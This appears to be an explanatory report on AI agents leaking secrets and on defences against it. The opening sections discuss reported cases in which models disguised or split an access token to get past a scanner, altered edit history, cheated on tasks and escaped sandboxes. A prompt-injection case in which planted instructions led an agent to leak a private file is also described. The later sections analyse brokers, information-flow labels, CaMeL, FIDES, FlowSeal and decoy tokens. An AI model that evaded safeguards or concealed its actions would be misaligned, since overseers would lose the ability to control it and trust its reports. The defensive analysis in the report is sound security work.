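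Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had two models continue them. One had only learned to predict text, and the other was the finished model. If imitation fully explained the misbehaviour, both should misbehave about equally often. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the text predictor, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. Later training therefore seems to have added to the kind of behaviour seen in the token case. In some cases, a text search also found training examples that had reinforced closely related actions. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the opening of each transcript may contain hints of misbehaviour that a text predictor would continue.

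A model may also give too little weight to the purpose of a block. Alder's scanner blocks strings of a certain form to stop models from using or revealing a token where they shouldn't. A model that disguises the token follows the scanner's rule but defeats its purpose. Misunderstanding might explain this in some cases, but the early Mythos Preview had acknowledged that the block was appropriate before it tried to get past it. Explicit warnings don't always prevent such attempts either. The April card mentions some that came after Claude Code had explicitly warned against working around an obstacle.

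A related explanation is that the model forgot its instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training on this helped. thezvi doubts that the model had forgotten it was not supposed to escape or exploit its surroundings, and thinks its goal overrode its instructions. The token case supports this doubt, since the model wrote that it was circumventing a scanner and so had not forgotten the scanner. It might still have forgotten an earlier instruction about which material it could use.

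Intent to conceal is the most serious explanation, but the July model told the user what it was doing when it hid the token from a program. Anyone who read the comments could have stopped it. By contrast, the early Mythos Preview versions that altered the edit history or the margin of error left people with a false impression. In those cases, Anthropic also found internal activity that it associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion. This is only supporting evidence, because such activity might appear whenever a model handles material about concealment. The model's written remark about looking "not implausibly tight" is harder to explain without intent to conceal.

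A model that announces an evasion still doesn't have permission for it, however, and its comment may go unread in a session lasting many hours. Known cases also probably overstate how open models are, because announced evasions are easier to catch. Suppose there are 100 evasions, half of them announced. If a company finds 90% of the announced ones and 10% of the silent ones, it will know of 45 announced and 5 silent evasions, and will conclude that its models are open 90% of the time. thezvi makes a similar point about sandbox escapes. Many were discovered because the model was reporting finished work, and an escape for some other reason might leave no such message. thezvi also warns that repeated patching could teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

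In the token case, persistence and weak regard for the block are enough to explain what OpenAI reported, without any intent to deceive people. OpenAI could test this with the replays it already runs by varying what the model learns when the scanner blocks it. If offering a legitimate way to request access ended the evasion, the model had probably evaded the scanner because it lacked a safe alternative. If explaining the block ended it, the model had probably not understood the block's purpose. If the model kept evading but stopped announcing it once it learned that someone would read its comments, that would suggest concealment. The published replay measured how many unwanted actions the new safeguards caught, but as thezvi points out, a model that rarely attempts them would have been a better result.

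## Protections that do not depend on recognising the secret

OpenAI's July model could split the access token because it had the token. OpenAI responded mainly with better monitoring and training, but a company can also keep the token away from the agent. If the agent has to read a secret, the company can track where data came from, regardless of how the agent words it.

### Letting another program hold the token

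Suppose Alder has an agent that answers questions about deliveries and needs addresses from the customer database. In the simplest arrangement, the database token sits in a settings file that the agent can read. Alder could instead give the token to a broker, a separate program that uses it on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent asks the broker for the address of customer 4417.
2. The broker checks that this agent may look up addresses.
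3. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it to the database.
4. The broker passes the address back to the agent, without the token.

The agent never receives any of the token's 238 bits, so it can't leak them by encoding, splitting or hiding anything. If Alder replaced the token, the agent's output would be the same, so the arrangement satisfies noninterference for the token. This holds only if the agent can't read the broker's files and the broker never prints the token in an error message.

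Many organisations leave credentials where agents can read them. GitGuardian (2026) found 24,008 different secrets in published settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It also found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines infected in an attack on software suppliers, or almost five per machine. That attack didn't involve agents, but an agent with access to the same files could have read the secrets.

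The broker must also control where it sends the token. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious project redirect the program's requests to an attacker's server with the user's key attached. Alder should therefore set the database's address in the broker, where neither the agent nor a downloaded file can change it.

Some tools can't work through a broker and need their own credential. For these, Alder can issue one that expires after fifteen minutes and opens only the address records. The agent holds this credential, so disguising it can once again get it past a scanner, but a thief can use it only until it expires.

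A broker doesn't stop anyone from misusing the access it provides. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs planted instructions in a public post on GitHub, and an agent that read the post copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. The attack worked without the researchers obtaining a credential, because the agent already had permission to read the private repository.

Narrower permissions would have prevented that leak, but they can't separate a good request from a bad one of the same kind. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 test cases in which the attack and the user's task called for the same type of action. Similarly, Alder's broker can't distinguish looking up an address for a thief from looking one up for a delivery. Limiting lookups to 200 a day would help, since copying a list of 50,000 customers would then take 250 days, but it wouldn't stop a thief who needs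 only one address.

### Restricting where data can go

Alder can also block all network traffic from the agent except to a few approved destinations. The agent then can't send anything to a thief's server, however well it disguises the data. But unauthorised people may be able to read what it sends to an approved destination. In the Noma Labs test, the private file stayed on GitHub, where the agent was supposed to work, but anyone could read it there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that an agent allowed to send email can similarly put sensitive data in a plausible message.

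A useful rule therefore has to take into account who can read each page or mailbox, and also cover less obvious routes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends treating a displayed link to an unapproved site as a public channel, because the link's address can carry data to that site.

A fixed message format also helps, such as the one that let the delivery agent report only three outcomes. But it protects the long token much better than the merger date.

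### Denning's lattice

Limits on where the agent can send data apply to everything it sends, whether or not it is confidential. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before data leaves.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave this idea its mathematical form. Each piece of data belongs to a security class. A → B means that information in class A may flow to class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from data in A and B. A program may store a result computed from a₁, …, aₙ in a place b only if

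class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The rule doesn't depend on what the computation does, so it treats copying, summarising, translating and base64 encoding alike. The classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes combine into the single least restrictive class to which data from both may flow.

A convenient label is a list of the people who may read the data. The data may then flow only to a place whose readers are all on the list, and data derived from two sources gets only the names on both lists.

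Say Alder's chief executive has an agent that handles email. It reads a memo about the merger and then a question from the printer:

| Step | Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the memo | "We merge on 3 June 2027" | Chief executive, lawyer |
| The agent reads the printer's email | "How much letterhead will you need this summer?" | Chief executive, printer |
| The agent drafts a reply | "Enough to last until the first Thursday in June" | Chief executive |
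| The agent tries to send the reply to the printer | The same | The printer is not on the list, so the check blocks the message |

The reply contains neither "merge" nor "3 June", so Alder's pattern rule would have passed it. The label blocks it because the agent had read the memo before writing the reply. If the agent rewrote or encoded the reply, the label would stay the same, because ordinary software keeps the labels and the agent can't edit them.

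The check would also block "The same as last year, please", which reveals nothing. It cannot detect which parts of a reply depend on the memo, so it treats them all as dependent.

A program can also reveal information by not doing something, as program B in the earlier example revealed the secret bit by printing nothing. Denning calls this an implicit flow. If Alder's agent normally orders letterhead every spring but doesn't after reading the memo, the printer may draw a conclusion even though there was no message for a scanner to check. Denning's model covers implicit flows between stored values but leaves out covert channels.

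### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems published in 2025 apply this approach to language-model agents, mainly to stop attackers who plant instructions in web pages or emails. Both separate planning from reading (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one language model turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any outside data. A second model reads the outside data but can't change the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks each action against a policy.

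*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data under a name such as "email 1" and gives the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the email on without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also limit that answer to yes or no, which a policy may treat less strictly because it carries little information.

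In the Alder example, the chief executive's agent could leave the memo under its stored name while it answered the printer. The harmless reply would then go through, because the memo's label would never have reached the conversation.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The completion rates below average the four groups of tasks, with GPT-4o as the model:

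| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Completion still fell from 84% with an unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent doubled to 16%. The counts of successful attacks exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three for FIDES with policies.

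The labels in this test were also unusually good. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. The result of zero therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right.

CaMeL's usefulness varies even more between tests. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. SecureClaw's developers later tested CaMeL against their own competing system (*SecureClaw*, 2026). CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks (30%). SecureClaw completed 59 but let some attacks through. The developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may explain part of the drop from 67%.

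AgentDojo also suits a system that plans everything in advance, because only 6 of its tasks require a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require one, for example because a website tells the agent to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without protection and none with CaMeL. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent had few chances to leak anything because it couldn't finish any of the tasks.

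A planner can allow for surprises by writing alternative branches into the program. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker could still use misleading images to steer the agent down one of the permitted branches. The researchers left out the policies on where data may go, so their test doesn't measure how well CaMeL keeps secrets.

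None of these tests measured whether a model would disguise a secret on its own. Labels should help if one does, because disguising the text doesn't change its label.

### FlowSeal and the decision to release

FlowSeal is aimed more directly at private information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents it as protection against people who talk an assistant into revealing its owner's records. The owner, or software that reads existing access lists, first registers the sensitive records. A program outside the model then tracks which of them the assistant has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For all other recipients, a separate language model compares the message with the records and decides whether it reveals anything.

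Assistants protected by FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. In three of those attacks, which the researchers designed, assistants protected by other methods leaked between 13% and 90%. With FlowSeal, assistants completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

FlowSeal added $0.017, or about 18%, to the cost of a run, and the paper reports that latency rose 37%, from 5.44 to 7.45 seconds. A run involved about fifty calls to a language model, so these times are probably the gaps between calls, which the paper reports for a later test. If so, a whole run took about 67% longer, because FlowSeal also made more calls.

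The low leak rate depends on the content checker. In one attack, 0.5% of the items leaked from the full system. When the researchers switched off the checker and let the messages through, 24.9% leaked. When they blocked those messages instead, the leak rate stayed low but the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality also depends on the checker, since it holds unless the checker wrongly approves a message.

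FlowSeal therefore still has to recognise secrets in messages to unfamiliar recipients, though it has an advantage over an ordinary semantic classifier because it tracks which records the agent has read. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrase is the checker's main weakness. They also tested FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts and found no leaks, but they counted only facts that appeared word for word.

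The harmless tasks didn't require the agent to reveal anything sensitive. In another test, someone had a legitimate reason to see a record, and its owner would have agreed if asked. FlowSeal delivered the information in 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the alternatives, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. At that rate, Alder's lawyers would fail to get the merger date about two times in three, unless Alder had listed them as trusted.

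Every labelling system needs some way to release data, a step researchers call declassification. One option is to ask a person to approve the release. Microsoft suggests asking only when a message would reach somebody who couldn't already read its sources, and showing the user who that is. This reduces the number of requests, which matters because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

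Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages has another exception. If the agent has read only trusted data, the policy lets it send a confidential message to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended this. That assumption is reasonable when the only danger is an attacker's planted instructions, but much weaker for unprompted evasion. For a secret like the merger date, Alder should check the readers in every case.

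### Labels that spread, and labels that are wrong

Labels accumulate as an agent works, a problem researchers call label creep. Once the chief executive's agent has read the merger memo, everything it writes in that session carries the memo's label. If the agent has a lasting memory, everything it writes in later sessions may carry the label too. Alder's staff would soon be approving every message by hand or asking to switch the system off.

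Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of restrictions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without language models. Fewer actions became restricted when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But direct contact adds connections to monitor. Linking every pair among n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the best arrangement for each task left some needless restrictions, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a way to release data.

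Another approach is to estimate which sources influenced a result and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the needless labels this way in one test, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. This makes the protection less certain, because a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed.

A label can also be wrong from the start, because it usually depends on where somebody stored the data. GitHub's experimental labels, for example, mark everything in a public repository as public, including a token that a developer pasted there by mistake. If a director puts "merger day" in a calendar that all of Alder's staff can read, the system will let the agent tell any of them. A pattern-based scanner might catch both mistakes, which is a good reason to keep one running.

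Labels can't track a fact that a model learned in training. Suppose Alder trains its customer chatbot on old emails, and one of them mentions the merger date. The chatbot may later reveal the date without opening any document. Labelling every reply confidential would make the chatbot useless to customers, so the only practical protection is to keep such emails out of the training data.

Companies have little experience with these systems so far. Microsoft announced in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Support in GitHub's command-line assistant was still experimental in June and covered only some tools.

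### Which protection suits which secret

| Protection | Access token | Merger date | Explanation of tax fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping it from the model | Works well, through a broker | Works for tasks that don't need the date | Rarely possible, because the model can write one from general knowledge |
| Labels | Useful if the agent must hold the token | The best fit, if the labels are right | Usually no source to label |
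| Approved destinations | Useful if the agent must hold the token | Useful if Alder knows who reads each one | Little use, because the customer is the approved recipient |
| Fixed formats | Strong, because the token is long | Weak, because a few answers reveal the date | Strong, but customers can't ask open questions |

To prevent forbidden content, Alder could limit the chatbot to a narrower task. A chatbot that can only pick from fifty approved answers about deliveries can't explain tax fraud. If Alder wants customers to be able to ask anything, it has to rely on the model's own refusals and on classifiers that judge meaning, and accept their errors.

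### Cancelling tokens and planting decoys

Some protections work only after a leak. Revoking (cancelling) a credential makes every copy useless, however the thief disguised it. Alder can do this even if it only suspects a leak. But someone has to do it, and GitGuardian's retest of credentials from 2022 showed that many owners never do. Credentials that expire automatically stop working even if nobody notices the leak. Alder can't revoke the merger date, though it could limit the damage by announcing the merger early.

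To detect a theft, Alder can plant decoy credentials, also called honeytokens. They look real but open nothing, and the service behind them raises an alarm when somebody tries one. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so false alarms should be rare. Disguising the credential doesn't help the thief either, because the thief has to restore it to its original form to use it. GitGuardian, which sells such decoys, points out that the alarm also works when an agent tries the credential. It could therefore reveal an agent that tries credentials nobody gave it, as Anthropic's models did at the login screens.

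Suppose a thief finds Alder's real token among four decoys, can't tell them apart and tries them in random order. The thief has a 4/5 chance of trying a decoy first, but might try the real token seconds later, so the decoy's alarm should automatically cancel the real token. If the thief can tell which token is real, for instance because a program's settings refer to it, the decoys don't help. They also give no warning when someone misuses a broker, because doing so doesn't require a credential.
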